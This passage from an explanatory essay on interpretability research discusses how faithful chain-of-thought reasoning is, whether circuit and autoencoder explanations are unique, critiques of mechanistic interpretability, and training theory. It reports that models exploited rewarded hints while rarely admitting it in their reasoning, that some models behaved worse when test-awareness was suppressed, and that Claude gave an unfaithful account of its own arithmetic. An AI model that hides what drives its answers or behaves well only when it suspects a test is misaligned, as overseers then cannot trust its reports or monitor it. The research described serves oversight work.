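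People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but the answer did so in only 28.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern across 10,506 cases. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. A company that hides its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, may therefore be hiding the part that more often mentions what influenced the answer.

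A model can also write out its reasoning after it has reached an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, which are simple programs trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easier questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before anyone could have guessed it from the text. Much of the reasoning that followed was, in the paper's word, "performative". This happened less on harder questions.

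That difference supports the main defence of reading a model's reasoning, that a model may need to write it out to solve a hard problem. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models use what they have written as a kind of external memory, storing intermediate results and retrieving them later. It also reports that they run several lines of computation in parallel and take shortcuts that the text does not show. So the text is probably a better guide to a long calculation than to a quick opinion. There is also some evidence of improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints significantly more often than ordinary models, even after allowing for false positives.

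More training may not help, though. Young notes that when Chen's team rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models did so but mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on that reasoning to catch cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

### Too many explanations for one small network

Researchers who look inside a network don't have to trust the network's description of itself, but they can still fool themselves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

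People can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". To find out which way a network uses, researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can compute XOR by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could try every circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

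Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When they repeated the search on many small networks, none had only one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had only one by this one. A larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

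Large language models may have fewer competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to do several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to fit in a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether the number of explanations matters. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a network, it may not need to be the only one.

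That reply works for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs. In a large model, two explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far could make different predictions for the next input, and researchers would not know which to believe.

### Readable features in random networks

Features like the one for Texas raise a similar problem. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's activations x as a sum,

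x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction that is supposed to stand for one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Training makes nearly all the z's zero for any given word, so only a few features are active at once. A typical autoencoder for a small language model has tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label, so another language model writes a description of each feature based on passages where it is active. A feature scores high for readability if its description helps predict where else it will be active.

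In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random models could not have learned anything about language, but in many cases their features scored about as well on the interpretability metrics as those of trained models. The gap was smallest for the largest models.

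This is probably because even a random network responds the same way each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", for example, and describe it correctly. When the researchers scrambled a trained model's input so that a word was represented differently each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues say this does not make the features of trained models meaningless. In the later layers of those models, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, whereas in the random models they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. The readability score does not measure this difference, so a high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

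A sparse autoencoder can perform about as well when some of its parameters are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parameters at or near random values and trained only the rest. On a trained language model, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out particular concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to the model's behaviour.

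Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. Three of the four kinds they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones. The fourth kind found 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where all the features were equally common. Better designs might solve the problem, but with a real model nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

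The experiments on Claude answer this criticism better than a readability score does. Lindsey and colleagues predicted that swapping Texas for California would produce Sacramento, which is much more specific than predicting that something would change. But given the near tie on precise changes, successful edits alone do not prove that researchers have found a model's real parts.

### Whether to keep looking

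Results like these have led some people to think mechanistic interpretability is misguided. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers want to explain terabytes of weights briefly enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model wouldn't need to be so big. A short explanation also leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

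The article lists methods that excited researchers at first but later disappointed them. One mapped which parts of a picture affected a network's output, but some of these maps hardly changed when researchers randomized parts of the network. In another case, researchers spent months studying how DeepMind's Chinchilla model did one narrow task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The article recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study storms without following each molecule.

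The argument about length is sound for a complete explanation of a model, but people rarely need one. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot misread a contract only needs an explanation of that mistake, which might be short. The article's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far. Researchers now know a good deal about how small networks add, and they have shown that Claude's account of its own arithmetic was wrong. Still, these results have not yet made large models much more reliable.

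In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on addition with 113 numbers, announced a more "pragmatic" approach. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead start from a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge its work by whether it made a measurable difference. One precedent for this approach was a test Anthropic had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed activations connected with the idea of being tested, to find out whether the model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test. In some cases it then behaved worse. The test did not require knowing how most of the model worked.

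Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about research that aims only at understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and under this approach it has to compete with easier methods that don't look inside. A project that discovers how a model represents time, for example, might improve no safety score and lose its funding. A method can also raise a score without anyone learning why it works. Rocketdyne's engineers could reasonably rely on tests for the F-1, but test results for one language model may not carry over to the next, while a general understanding of language models might.

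### Activations in words

Some newer tools have a language model describe another model's activations directly, without labelling features. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model is concealing information. A *natural language autoencoder* uses two models. The first describes the activations in ordinary sentences, and the second tries to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations.

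These tools are much easier to use than a graph of features because anyone can read the result. But the model that writes the description is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. The researchers who developed natural language autoencoders warn that it may describe something that isn't in the activations, and that they can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Even a successful reconstruction doesn't fully prove that the description is accurate, since some of the information might be in the choice of words rather than the meaning of the sentences.

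So a reader may get another fluent but unfaithful explanation, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. The descriptions can still serve as leads. If one indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can suppress the relevant activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Towards a theory of training

Other researchers are trying to explain how networks learn in general. In 2026 a group of theorists argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is taking shape, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They hope to find laws for the quantities in training that can be measured and predicted, roughly as physics did for engines.

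One approach is to simplify a network until theorists can solve the mathematics. For example, if they leave the fixed curve σ out of every neuron, they can calculate the whole course of training under certain assumptions. This simplified network learns the strongest patterns in its data before the weaker ones, in fairly sudden steps. Real networks sometimes do something similar. Another approach is to imagine layers with infinitely many neurons, where random differences between neurons average out.

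The second approach has already saved developers money. The best step size for training, η, normally changes as a network grows, and finding it by trial and error is very expensive for a large model. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the theory of very wide networks to work out how to scale a network so that the best settings stay nearly the same. Their method is closer to Diesel's, which started from Carnot's limit, than to Rocketdyne's testing of 210 injectors. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than a published model of the same size.

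So far the theory is much better at describing totals and averages, such as a network's overall error, than what a particular network has learned from its data. An engineer can use Carnot's formula to work out that an engine wastes most of its heat, but someone still has to take the engine apart to find the leaking valve. For large language models, researchers using tracing methods were able to do this kind of detailed inspection, in part, for about a quarter of the prompts in Anthropic's study.
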